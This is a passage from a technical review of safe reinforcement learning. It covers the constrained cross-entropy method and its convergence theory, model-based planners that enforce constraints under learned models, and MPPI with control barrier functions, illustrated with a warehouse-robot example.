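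$$L(v;\rho)=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim f_v}\big[\,G(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}\{H(\theta)\le \xi_H(\rho,v)\}\,\big] & \text{if } \xi_H(\rho,v)>d,\\[4pt]\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim f_v}\big[\,U(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}\{U(\theta)\ge \xi_U(1-\rho,v)\}\,\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The quantile ξ_H(ρ, v) is the cost that a fraction ρ of policies do not exceed. In the first batch, it corresponds to the third-lowest cost, 7. The function U(θ) equals G(θ) if the policy is feasible and 0 otherwise, and ξ_U(1 − ρ, v) is the cut-off for the top fraction ρ of U values. In the second batch, that cut-off is 6.

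U ranks feasible policies above infeasible ones only if G is positive. A feasible policy with a return of −3 would rank below every infeasible one. In experiments where the objective could be zero or negative, Wen and Topcu used its exponential instead. This can change which policy ranks highest. If the exponential is applied to each trajectory's score, as their notation indicates, a policy that scores 0 or 4 with equal probability averages about 27.8, while one that always scores 3 averages about 20.1. The first policy then ranks higher, although its mean score is 2.

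Elites are rare events under f_v when ρ is small. The ideal importance-sampling distribution for L gives each elite a probability proportional to G times its density under f_v, and gives everything else zero. The refit projects a mixture of this ideal distribution and f_v back onto the chosen family. Wen and Topcu show that this step also follows the gradient of log L, provided one holds the set of elites fixed while differentiating, a condition that matters for feasibility.

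### What the convergence theorems establish

As the step size shrinks, the randomness of individual batches averages out. The sampling distribution then comes to follow a smooth path, which Wen and Topcu describe by an ordinary differential equation:

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim f_v}\big[G(\theta)\,S(\theta)\,\Gamma(\theta)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim f_v}\big[G(\theta)\,S(\theta)\big]}-\eta .$$

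Γ(θ) stands for the quantities that the refit averages (θ and θ² for a one-dimensional Gaussian), and η is their average under f_v. S(θ) is 1 if θ would be an elite and 0 otherwise. If the spread of the distribution is fixed, the equation moves the mean towards the return-weighted average of the elites, at a speed equal to the distance between the mean and that average. At an equilibrium, the mean equals that average.

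The main theorem is that, with probability one, η converges to a connected "internally chain recurrent" set of this equation. A point is *chain recurrent* if a path that starts there can return to it, either unaided or with a finite number of nudges, however small the nudges have to be. An internally chain recurrent set consists of such points, and a path that starts inside it never leaves. A resting point is one example, and a closed loop is another, since a path on a loop keeps coming back. A point on a slope that leads down to a resting point is not chain recurrent, because sufficiently small nudges can't carry the path back up. The theorem therefore rules out endless drift but allows the algorithm to cycle.

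Two further theorems concern resting points. Write L̃ for the right-hand side of the equation, and suppose that it is the gradient, with respect to v, of some function φ(v). Along any path,

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=\tilde L^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}_v[\Gamma(\theta)]^{-1}\,\tilde L\;\ge 0,$$

so φ keeps rising until the path reaches an equilibrium. This excludes loops, since a path can't rise all the way round and end at the height where it began. Wen and Topcu prove that an equilibrium at an isolated local maximum of φ attracts every path that starts close enough to it. If all equilibria are isolated, the algorithm converges to one of them with probability one. When v is a single number, φ always exists. With more parameters, L̃ need not be the gradient of anything, so the existence of φ is a real condition.

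The theorems also need several assumptions about the algorithm and the problem:

- The number of policies per iteration must grow as a power of the iteration number. If it grows as the square root, a run that starts with 100 policies per iteration uses 1,000 by iteration 100. The step sizes must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.
- The quantiles must be unique. If exactly 30% of policies cost 2 and the rest cost 8, every number from 2 to 8 is a 0.3-quantile of cost. With a budget of 5, the rule for choosing between the two rankings would then be ambiguous.
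- G must be bounded and stay above some positive number, and H must be bounded.
- The possible values of θ and of v must form compact sets, which in this setting means closed and bounded ones, and v must stay in the interior of its set. A Gaussian gives some probability to arbitrarily large θ, so strictly speaking the theorems apply to a truncated version.
- L̃ must be continuous, the differential equation must have a unique solution from each starting point, and the covariance matrix of Γ(θ) must be positive definite.

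Wen and Topcu think the boundedness and compactness conditions are unlikely to be restrictive in practice. The requirement that batches grow is more restrictive, since many implementations use a fixed batch size.

The theorems do not guarantee a global optimum, and Wen and Topcu note that the algorithm can converge to a local one. (By contrast, Joseph and Bhatnagar claim a proof of global optimisation for a variant of CEM that handles noisy objectives.) The theorems also give no rate of convergence, whereas Lu and colleagues bound the number of policy-gradient evaluations. Because the theorems describe only the long-run behaviour of the sampling distribution, they do not bound the number of infeasible policies the robot will run while learning.

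### Does the limit have to be feasible?

None of the three theorems in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that the algorithm's limit is feasible, and it might be infeasible for several reasons, though one reviewer, in the reviews NIPS published, credited the algorithm with almost sure convergence to a feasible local maximum.

The surrogate objective L can be higher for an infeasible distribution than for a feasible one. In the two-route example with ρ = 0.3, a distribution concentrated near p = 1 is far over budget and has an L of about 0.3 × 10 = 3. One concentrated just below p = 1/4 is feasible and has an L of about 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. Maximising L literally would therefore mean choosing the robot that always drives through the walkway.

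The algorithm itself does better than this in the example. When it starts near p = 1, it selects the lowest-cost policies and moves towards lower p, even though this lowers L. It can do this because the update holds the set of elites fixed and only makes those elites more likely. This is reassuring for problems in which cost falls steadily towards the feasible region, but it also means that one can't infer feasibility from the fact that the update follows a gradient of log L.

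The algorithm can get stuck when cost does not fall steadily. Suppose the robot crosses the walkway at its narrowest point, at a cost of 7, and a small change of route in either direction makes the crossing longer. A detour with zero cost exists, but its parameters are ten standard deviations away, so fewer than one draw in 10²³ would find it. The lowest-cost policies cluster evenly around the narrow crossing, so if their returns are similar, they average to the crossing itself. The algorithm then stays there with every policy it samples over budget, and the theorems do not rule this out.

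Even when the algorithm settles in the feasible region, many of the policies it draws can be infeasible. In the two-route example with ρ = 0.3 and the standard deviation of p fixed at 0.02, the elites are the policies in a band just below p = 1/4 that holds 30% of the probability. Return varies by less than 1% across this band, so the weights have little effect, and at equilibrium the mean lies in the middle of the band. That leaves 35% of the probability below the band and 35% above it, where policies are over budget. The mean policy, p ≈ 0.242, is feasible, with an expected cost of about 4.85, but about a third of the policies drawn are not. Letting the spread shrink makes the violations smaller, but not necessarily rarer.

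The designer also has to turn the final distribution into a single policy. Lindner and colleagues return its mean, a natural choice that doesn't always satisfy the constraints. If half of the elites steer left around a pillar and half steer right, a policy with the average parameters might hit the pillar.

Finally, the algorithm ranks policies using estimated costs rather than true ones. Policy A from the first section, which averages a cost of 10 but has none in 90% of episodes, has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of incurring no cost in ten test episodes. It would then look feasible under a budget of 5, and if it also had a high return, it would probably be selected as an elite. The more policies the algorithm samples, the more likely it is that some infeasible policy will look feasible by chance. The theory rules out such mistakes only in the limit, where the estimates converge to the true values.

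### The navigation experiments

Wen and Topcu tested the algorithm on a simulated robot with local sensors that moves in a plane containing a goal region and a bad region. Each episode lasted 30 steps. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 30 units each. They used four pairs of objectives and constraints and ran each experiment five times.

| Experiment | Objective | Constraint |
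|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time in the goal, plus a bonus for time in a certain strip of the map | Reach the goal in at least half of episodes |
| 2 | Closest distance to the bad region during the episode | Visit the goal in at least half of episodes |
| 3 | Same as in 2 | Spend at least 5 steps in the goal on average |
| 4 | Same as in 1 | Visit the goal without ever entering the bad region, in at least half of episodes |

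Most of these constraints require the robot to complete a task rather than set safety limits. Only the fourth involves the bad region, and a robot that enters it in half of its episodes can still be feasible. The experiments therefore test how well the algorithm satisfies an average constraint.

Some of the objectives and constraints are *non-Markovian*, meaning that they aren't sums of scores that depend only on the current state and action. In the fourth experiment, for example, a robot in the goal satisfies the requirement only if it hasn't previously entered the bad region. The constrained cross-entropy method needs no change to handle this case, since it uses only the overall values for each trajectory.

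Wen and Topcu compared the constrained cross-entropy method with CPO and with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the unconstrained algorithm on which CPO builds. Starting from random infeasible policies, their method found feasible ones in all four experiments. CPO either needed many more samples to find a feasible policy or converged to an infeasible one, especially when the constraint was non-Markovian. TRPO, which maximises only the objective, did not satisfy the constraints.

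They also repeated the first experiment from a feasible starting policy. CPO soon left the feasible region and then behaved much as before. The constrained cross-entropy method also left the region early, but it returned much faster than it had reached the region from an infeasible start. A safe starting policy therefore does not guarantee safety during learning. The elite rule does not prevent such exits, because as long as enough of the batch is feasible, the algorithm refits to the policies with the highest return, and these can lie close to the limit.

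In the fourth experiment, TRPO used a fixed penalty with a coefficient of 100. Its policies were either infeasible or far inside the limit, a pattern similar to the abrupt changes in the two-route example. The constrained cross-entropy method achieved a higher objective value than any feasible policy that TRPO or CPO found.

These results support the two-stage ranking, but the learning curves are not fully comparable. The curves for CPO and TRPO show the return and cost of one policy, while those for the constrained cross-entropy method show averages over the whole sampling distribution. The average cost can be within the budget even when a third of the policies exceed it. CPO also satisfied its constraint much less reliably here than in the experiments of Achiam and colleagues. Wen and Topcu suggest that errors in estimating its gradients and second derivatives may be responsible.

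Two reviewers pointed out that all the experiments came from a single domain, and one asked for a comparison on the simulated robots that Achiam and colleagues had used. The same reviewer asked why one should not combine ordinary CEM with a Lagrange multiplier, which could reuse existing algorithms and convergence proofs. That combination would also have been the most informative baseline, because it would have shown whether the advantage over CPO came from the feasibility-first ranking or simply from searching by sampling. The published paper does not include this baseline.

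Wen and Topcu's journal version of the same title (2021) adds a second example, a constrained linear-quadratic regulator. This is a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and its optimal policy can be computed for comparison. They report that the algorithm converged to the global optimum "with high probability". Wen's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications* (2019), compares 50 learned policies with the optimal one for each of several network structures. These results are stronger evidence about the quality of the solutions than the navigation task provides, but they are empirical and cover only one well-behaved problem.

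### Sample efficiency and several constraints

Wen and Topcu concede that their method will probably need more samples than gradient-based methods, especially in high dimensions. A gradient method uses the individual actions in a trajectory to compute how to change the policy. The constrained cross-entropy method reduces each policy to two numbers, G and H, which give no information about policies it has not tried. The network in the navigation experiments has 900 weights between its two hidden layers alone, so a batch of policies covers very little of the space of possible weights.

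However, the evaluations are independent, so they can run in parallel. Wen and Topcu see the method as most useful for low-level policies in a hierarchy, where a higher-level policy sets intermediate goals and so narrows the range of states each low-level policy must handle.

Padakandla (2022), in *Data Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, calls the original method highly sample-inefficient and objects that it has to try unsafe actions to evaluate them. Her variant keeps the return-weighted update but estimates each candidate's return and cost from a fixed set of earlier data. The robot then does not have to run the candidates, but the estimates depend on how well the data cover the states a candidate would visit.

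With several constraints, it is no longer obvious which policy violates them least. Lindner and colleagues rank policies first by the number of constraints they violate, then by the total size of the violations, and then by return. They used this rule to tune five-parameter driving controllers at a simulated intersection. The true limits allowed speeding in up to 20% of steps, driving too close to another car in up to 20%, leaving the road in up to 10% and colliding in up to 5%.

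Ranking controllers first by how many constraints they violate can produce odd results. A controller that collides in half of all steps but respects the other limits violates one constraint, so it ranks above a controller that speeds in 21% of steps and leaves the road in 11%, which violates two. Most people would consider the second controller safer. The rule also treats all constraints as equally important. When constraints conflict with the task, feasibility-first ranking can bring the robot to a halt, as it did in all 20 runs of a navigation test in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026), which a later section discusses.

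Lindner and colleagues also found that their version sometimes failed to find any feasible controller when the feasible set was small. They think this is probably because it relies on random exploration to find its first feasible candidate. In those cases they used a default controller that satisfies the constraints by standing still before the intersection, with a return of zero.

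## How do planners keep constraints when their model of the world is learned?

The constrained cross-entropy method samples whole policies and has to run each one to score it. A planner with a model of the system can avoid most of those runs. It does the same kind of search over short sequences of actions and uses the model to predict the return and cost of each. The robot executes only the first action of the resulting plan, observes its new state and plans again. This is called *model predictive control* (MPC). If the model predicts the cost correctly, the warehouse robot can reject a route through the walkway without driving it first.

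Usually the robot has to learn the model, most often a neural network, from the transitions it has recorded so far. The planner enforces the constraint in this learned model, so a plan that satisfies the constraint there may violate it in the real environment.

### Why searching makes model errors worse

Suppose a planner draws 500 action sequences, each with a true cost of 8 against a budget of 5. The model's prediction errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. About 33 of the 500 predictions (7%) will then be 5 or lower. If the planner needs 12 elites, it will take them all from these 33 sequences, even though their true costs are over budget.

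Errors in a learned model are worse than the lucky test episodes of the previous section. If a policy looked feasible by chance, running it again would probably expose it. A model makes the same error every time it evaluates the same plan, so later batches of plans gather around that error instead of averaging it out. This is usually called *model exploitation*. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) adds that the problem is worse when the robot learns from a fixed set of old data, because it never gets to try the plan and correct the prediction.

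Replanning helps somewhat, since each new plan starts from the robot's actual state. But the correction comes too late if the first action takes the robot too close to the walkway to stop before reaching it.

### Pessimism over several models

One remedy is to train several models and believe the worst of them. In the method of Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, an ensemble of four or five neural networks predicts the next state, each trained on a different 80% of the data. A separate classifier predicts whether a state violates the constraint (c = 1) or not (c = 0). For each action sequence, every network b produces its own trajectory of states x^b, and the planner computes

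$$\hat G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B} r(x^b_{t+1}),\qquad \hat C=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\beta^t\,\max_{b}\, c(x^b_{t+1}).$$

The predicted return is an average over the B networks, but the predicted cost at each step, called the robust cost, is the highest that any network gives. If three of four networks predict that the robot will pass beside a hazard and the fourth predicts that it will clip the edge, the average cost of that step is 0.25 and the robust cost is 1. The network that gives the highest cost can differ from step to step, so the total robust cost can exceed the total under any single network.

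The elite rule also differs slightly from Wen and Topcu's. If at least one sequence has no predicted violation, the planner discards all sequences that do and refits to the best of those that remain, up to 12. If every sequence has a predicted violation, it refits to the 12 with the lowest cost. Discarding the violating sequences keeps unsafe plans out of the average, but if only one sequence remains, the refitted distribution has no spread and the search ends early.

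In the fallback case, the planner's choice depends on the discount β. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.4, so a violation at the first step counts as 1, while violations at all later steps together count as less than 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.67. The planner therefore prefers violating the constraint at every step after the first to violating it only at the first. This is reasonable for a robot that replans before the second step.

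Liu and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, with three random seeds per task. For comparison, they gave the same models to two planners that subtract a large penalty for violations, one using ordinary CEM and one simply picking the best of 5,000 random sequences. These are the average numbers of violations in the first 10,000 training steps:

| Task | Robust CEM | CEM with penalty | Random search with penalty |
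|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

All three planners share the same models, so the difference comes from how they select plans. The robust planner's reward was slightly lower. It converged after about 10,000 steps, including 5,000 of initial random data, while a model-free Lagrangian method needed 4 million. Liu and colleagues call this a 40-fold improvement, but by their figures it is 400-fold. The dynamics were easier to learn because the planner used the relative coordinates of nearby objects instead of Safety Gym's standard simulated lidar.

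An ensemble can reveal an error only when its members disagree. If the training data includes no wet floors, all the networks may confidently predict that the robot can brake on one.

### Adding uncertainty to the cost

The method in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, known as CAP, replaces the worst case with a surcharge that it can tune. With σ(x, u) as a measure of how uncertain the model is about action u in state x, a plan must satisfy

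$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(c(x_t,u_t)+\kappa\,\sigma(x_t,u_t)\big)\Big]\le d,$$

where the hat means that the expectation is over the model's predictions. Suppose that a plan has a predicted cost of 4 and a total uncertainty of 2, and the budget is 5. The plan then counts as costing 4 + 2κ, so it is acceptable if κ is at most 0.5. With κ = 0.25 it counts as 4.5 and the robot may use it, while with κ = 1 it counts as 6 and the robot must find another.

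CAP adjusts κ after each episode, using the cost J_C that the robot actually incurred:

$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\big).$$

Suppose κ is 0.25, the step size α is 0.2, and the robot's real cost is 7. Then κ rises to 0.65, and a plan with the same predicted cost and uncertainty now has an adjusted cost of 5.3, which is over budget. If new data later confirm the predicted cost of 4 and reduce the uncertainty to 0.5, the adjusted cost falls to about 4.3 and the plan becomes acceptable again, even though κ hasn't changed.

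The update for κ looks just like the one for a Lagrange multiplier, but κ multiplies uncertainty instead of cost, so it has little effect where the robot has plenty of data. κ can oscillate for the same reason a multiplier can. The paper describes the update as a proportional–integral controller, but the printed rule has only the integral term, and the paper's plots show κ oscillating as it declines.

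The guarantee comes from a bound on how far a policy's true cost can exceed its predicted cost. At each step, the model predicts the wrong next state for the robot with probability D(x, u), the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. Each error can raise the expected future cost by at most V, the largest such cost from any state. If the penalty κσ(x, u) is at least γV·D(x, u) everywhere, any policy that meets the constraint in the model with the penalty added to its cost also meets the original constraint in reality.

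The designer does not know D, but with finitely many states and actions it is possible to bound it from the number of times n(x, u) that the robot has tried action u in state x. CAP's theorem shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that meets the inflated constraint is feasible if

$$\sigma(x,u)=\sqrt{\frac{|X|}{8\,n(x,u)}\,\ln\frac{4\,|X|\,|U|}{\delta}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa=\gamma V,$$

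with |X| states and |U| actions. Replacing the 4 with 4K extends the guarantee to every policy over K training episodes. This is still a constraint on average cost, but with high probability it holds throughout learning.

The bound requires a lot of data. The paper's test problem is an 8 × 8 grid with four actions, so |X| = 64 and |U| = 4. With δ = 0.05, σ is about √(79/n). Since D is never more than 1, the bound is uninformative for an action until the robot has tried it about 80 times in that state. Training collected 500 samples in each of 30 rounds, an average of 59 per state–action pair across 256 pairs. The paper acknowledges that the theoretical surcharge can leave no feasible policy, and in practice it uses κ/√n with the adaptive κ.

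With this practical version, none of the policies exceeded the cost limit in any of 100 random grids. Without a surcharge, an average of 10 of the 30 policies exceeded it, and the final return was almost the same (0.50 compared with 0.49). These results are better evidence for the adaptive rule than for the paper's theorem, since the theorem doesn't cover the surcharge used in the experiment. The paper nevertheless presents them as confirmation of the theorem.

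For continuous problems, CAP uses the constrained cross-entropy method as its planner and takes σ from an ensemble of networks, without a guarantee. On a simulated two-legged runner with a speed budget of 152, 100,000 steps of training (100 episodes) gave these results:

| Weight κ | Return | Final cost (limit 152) | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1588 | 198 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1774 | 180 | 70 |
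| 1 | 1093 | 112 | 0 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 1456 | 144 | 1.7 |

The constrained cross-entropy method with no allowance for model error (first row) ended 30% over budget. A fixed weight of 1 prevented every violation, but its return was 25% lower than with the adaptive weight. A Lagrangian method without a model took a million steps to reach a similar return (1437), with 108 episodes over budget.

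CAP did less well on a racing game that it had to learn from images, where the car was never supposed to skid. The adaptive version still skidded in 93 episodes, compared with 184 at κ = 0. A fixed weight of 1 reduced the number to 30, but the car made little progress round the track.

### Training through the optimiser

The methods so far try to make the planner cautious about a given model. Another approach is to train the planner's components to produce good plans. A model that predicts the next state more accurately on average isn't always better for control, because only some prediction errors change which plan the planner chooses.

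Ordinary CEM gives no signal for this kind of training because each candidate is either an elite or not, and a tiny change in the model usually doesn't change which ones are. *Constrained Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore uses a soft selection, giving each candidate a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to the number of elites k. The final plan changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so gradients can pass through the search. In principle, these gradients can improve the dynamics and cost models. In the printed training loop, however, they update only a decoder, which narrows the search by expanding a short code into a full action sequence, while the dynamics model has its own loss.

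The method makes one soft selection by reward and another by constraint violation, and blends them with weights α and 1 − α. It therefore no longer strictly puts feasible plans first, because a dangerous plan with a high reward can still get a weight of up to α. Puzzlingly, the paper reports that violations fall as α rises, even though a larger α, as the paper defines it, gives reward more influence.

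On a Safety Gym navigation task, the method had about 30 violations in the first 5,000 steps, compared with 56 for a planner using ordinary CEM and 812 for CPO. In a simulated office building, the planner had to save electricity while keeping occupants comfortable. On a test day, it never broke the comfort limits, while ordinary CEM broke them three times and CPO four times. It used about 1% more energy than ordinary CEM and 12% less than a standard night-time schedule. When the planner also had to limit how often the chillers switched on and off, it had four chiller violations, half as many as ordinary CEM.

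The paper does not compare its method with Liu and colleagues' robust version. It describes its CEM baseline as unconstrained, so the results don't show whether training through the optimiser helps or whether any constrained planner would have done as well.

### Requiring plans to end somewhere familiar

Even with a perfect model, a short plan can satisfy every constraint and still lead to a violation. The robot in the earlier example is 1 m from the walkway, moving at 3 m/s, and can no longer stop in time. If it plans only 0.3 seconds ahead, a plan that keeps this speed ends 10 cm short of the walkway, so every state in the plan is permitted.

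Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LS3*, deal with this by restricting where a plan may end. Their robot sees only camera images, which a neural network compresses into 32 numbers, called the *latent state*. A classifier then estimates whether the robot has previously reached its goal from a given latent state. The planner uses CEM to find a sequence of H actions that satisfies two constraints in the model:

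- At each step, the probability of violating a constraint must be no more than a set limit.
- The plan must end, with high probability, in a state that the classifier accepts.

Wilcox and colleagues call the accepted states a "safe set". This is narrower than the set of permitted states and closer to a learned estimate of an invariant set, because it includes only states from which the robot has learned to finish the task. The set grows as the robot succeeds from new states. The robot must always have a plan that returns to the safe set, but it doesn't have to actually return, since it replans after every action. This requirement also tends to keep plans near states in the model's training data.

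A state can be safe even if one run through it later failed. The classifier therefore learns to give partial credit to any state whose successor it accepts, which mattered most on the hardest task. The method needs initial demonstrations and examples of constraint violations, and it offers no formal guarantee because the classifier can be wrong.

Wilcox and colleagues ran three simulated tasks with ten seeds each and measured success and violations over the whole of training:

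| Task | Success | Success without safe set | Violations | Violations without safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 99% | 82% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Reaching with an arm | 87% | 74% | 10% | 25% |
| Pushing three blocks | 65% | 37% | 11% | 12% |

The safe set raised the success rate on all three tasks but made little difference to violations in block-pushing. Two methods without a model had fewer violations there (3% and 5%), probably because they succeeded less often and so spent less time near the edge of the table. Wilcox and colleagues also had a surgical robot guide a cable past an obstacle. Their method learned to complete this task faster than the demonstrator did, while the two competing methods never learned it and had more violations.

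### Planning inside world models

A *world model* extends this approach by predicting future latent states, rewards and costs together, often from images alone. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses the constrained cross-entropy method to plan inside such a model. The planner samples action sequences at random and adds others from a policy trained only for reward, so that some candidates are likely to earn high reward. To compare each short plan with the budget for a whole episode, it assumes that cost continues to accumulate at the same rate. A predicted cost of 0.1 over 10 steps counts as 10 over an episode of 1,000 steps.

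A second version also subtracts a multiplier times the long-term cost when it ranks the feasible plans. A third uses a Lagrangian method to train a policy on imagined trajectories, and it runs faster because it doesn't plan at decision time.

Huang and colleagues tested these on five image-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a newer suite similar to Safety Gym. After 2 million steps, the third version earned about as much reward as an earlier world-model method, with 94% less cost. They describe the final average cost per episode as nearly zero.

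They also ran the constrained cross-entropy method with the true simulator in place of a learned model. It still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, so a better model alone would not have been enough. They attribute this to the method's short horizon and its lack of any estimate of later costs. *SafeDreamer*'s planner has no term for uncertainty and depends on the accuracy of the world model. Changing the size of the latent state or the way the model learned to reconstruct images greatly affected how far the cost fell.

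Later work has moved towards learning from recorded data, as *VLM-SAFE* (2025) does for driving. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that explicit uncertainty estimates have sometimes been unreliable indicators of where a model is wrong, which is a problem for any method like CAP. It also points out that simulating the cost cannot reveal a hazard the designer left out of the cost function.

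In Younger's experiments, planners using world models learned offline still violated constraints often. He trained the models on recorded Safety-Gymnasium data and compared two sampling-based planners, both with feasibility-first ranking, with a method that refines a sampled plan using gradients. All three had to satisfy a barrier constraint based on a learned estimate of the distance to the nearest hazard, and an episode ended at its first violation. In the main comparison, violations ended 21% of episodes with refinement and 25% with either sampler, although the samplers drew 128 times as many sequences. The difference is within the margin of error, and it disappears when all six of the ten-step models are included.

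Younger also found that between 93% and 98% of violations followed a plan that had already failed the safety check in the model. In these cases, the planner had found no acceptable plan and executed the least bad one. Model errors or short horizons may have led the robot into those situations, but a separate fallback controller, which Younger's system lacks, might still prevent many of the violations.

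Widening the safety margin around hazards does not reliably prevent violations. On the easier task, increasing the margin from 0 to 0.5 m cut the violation rate from 57% to 7% but also lost much of the reward. On the more crowded task, the violation rate fell from 37% to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m. The refinement method often found no feasible plan nearby at that margin.

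*JEPA-Shield* (2026) measures the world model's errors on held-out data and uses them to draw a tube around each predicted motion, wide enough to contain the true motion with a chosen probability. With 99 held-out errors, for example, a tube sized to the 95th smallest error would contain a new motion 95% of the time. A shield rejects plans whose tubes conflict with the physical constraints and falls back on a backup plan. The paper reports success rates of 84%, 82% and 99% in its closed-loop tests, with no observed violations.

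Its guarantee is a chance constraint at the boundaries between blocks of actions, for a plan that the robot carries out without replanning. The guarantee requires the robot to have a valid backup at the start and the new errors to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that they behave like further draws from the same source. Model exploitation can violate exchangeability, because a planner that searches thousands of plans may choose one for which the model's error is unusually large.

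## How can a planner that averages sampled trajectories keep hard limits?

Most of the planners in the previous section refit their search distribution to only the elites. *Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) instead averages all the samples, giving more weight to the better ones. Roboticists use it for fast driving and flight because it needs no gradients and can run thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics processor. But averaging doesn't enforce limits, so the result can break a constraint that every sample satisfied.

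### One planning step

MPPI maintains a *nominal* sequence of actions v₀, v₁, …, usually the remainder of the previous plan. Yin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Draw M sequences of Gaussian noise, ε¹ to εᴹ, and add each one to the nominal sequence.
2. Simulate the system under each perturbed sequence. Each simulation is a *rollout*.
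3. Give each rollout a score S, which adds up everything the designer wants to keep low, such as the distance to the goal.
4. Weight each rollout by exp(−S/λ), and shift the nominal sequence by the weighted average of the noise:

$$v_k \leftarrow v_k+\sum_{m=1}^{M} w^m\,\varepsilon_k^m,\qquad w^m=\frac{\exp(-S^m/\lambda)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(-S^j/\lambda)}.$$

5. Execute the first action, observe the new state and repeat.

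S works like a negative return, so lower is better. It includes the constraint cost described in earlier sections only if the designer adds a penalty for it.

Suppose the nominal speed is 1 m/s and three perturbations of −0.4, +0.2 and +0.5 have scores of 2, 3 and 4. With the *temperature* λ set to 1, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the new speed is 0.83 m/s. At λ = 0.1, the best sample gets nearly all the weight and the speed falls to 0.60 m/s. At a very high temperature, the three samples count equally and the speed rises to 1.10 m/s.

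The weighted average comes from the same kind of projection as the refit in the cross-entropy method. Here the ideal distribution gives each action sequence a density proportional to its original density times exp(−S/λ), and the weighted average estimates the mean of the Gaussian closest to this distribution.

### Why a penalty is not enough

The usual way to keep MPPI away from an obstacle is to add a penalty to S. This fails if all the rollouts collide, for instance because a gust has pushed the robot off course. If each rollout gets a penalty of 1,000, the factor exp(−1000/λ) appears in the numerator and denominator of every weight and cancels, so the planner chooses the same plan as it would with no penalty. A penalty that grows with the size of the violation would favour smaller violations, but the plan could still be unsafe.

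Averaging can also fail when all the samples are safe, as in the earlier example of steering round a pillar. Suppose a pillar straight ahead covers lateral positions from −0.5 to 0.5 m. One rollout passes it on the left, at +1 m, and another on the right, at −1 m. They have the same score, so each gets a weight of one half. The new plan is then ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0, which goes through the middle of the pillar.

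More samples do not help, because equal numbers on each side still average to 0. In practice, one side usually gets more samples by chance, but a split of 60 to 40 moves the plan only to 0.2. A lower temperature helps if one side has a better score. If the scores differ by 0.5, the plan passes at 0.24 when λ = 1 and at 0.99 when λ = 0.1. But no temperature can break an exact tie, and a very low one makes the plan depend on a few samples.

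Didier, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral*, explain the failure by showing that the update solves a least-squares problem,

$$\min_{\mathbf u}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M} w^m\,\big\|\mathbf u-\mathbf u^m\big\|^2,$$

where **u**ᵐ is the m-th sampled sequence. The solution is the plan closest to the samples overall, and the problem has no constraints to exclude the obstacle.

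### Control barrier functions

Many of the remedies use a *control barrier function* (CBF), a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. Suppose the system obeys ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, so that the action enters linearly. In its simplest form, the barrier condition permits an action u only if

$$\dot h(x,u)=\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\;\ge\;-a\,h(x),\qquad a>0.$$

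The system may approach the edge of the safe set, but it has to slow its approach as it gets closer. At the edge, where h = 0, the condition prevents h from decreasing further.

If the warehouse robot is at distance p from the walkway and its motors directly set its speed u towards the walkway, then ṗ = −u. With h = p, the condition becomes u ≤ ap. If a = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 3 m/s when 3 m away and at up to 1 m/s when 1 m away. Its distance is then always at least p(0)e^(−t), which is never zero, so the set p ≥ 0 is invariant. If something pushes the robot into the walkway, p becomes negative and the condition forces the robot to back out.

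The guarantee requires three things. The first is a model, because the condition depends on how the action changes h. The second is enough control authority. If the motors set acceleration instead of speed, the action does not appear in ṗ = −v. The standard fix is a *high-order* barrier, which applies the same condition to b = ḣ + ah = ap − v. With a = 1, a robot that is 3 m away and moving at 3 m/s is at the edge of b ≥ 0. It has to brake at 3 m/s² to keep b from becoming negative, but the brakes in the earlier example can manage only 2 m/s².

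The third requirement is a valid function, meaning one for which a permitted action exists everywhere in the set. For those brakes, h = p − v²/4 is valid, since full braking keeps it constant. On a wet floor that halves the braking power, the same function is no longer valid. Didier and colleagues object that earlier combinations of CBFs with MPPI typically use simple distance functions, which do not certify an invariant set. (The barrier transformations in the next section but one are a different tool, a change of coordinates.)

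### Safer samples and safer weights

Safety can enter MPPI through the distribution of samples, the rollouts, the weights or the action that the robot finally executes.

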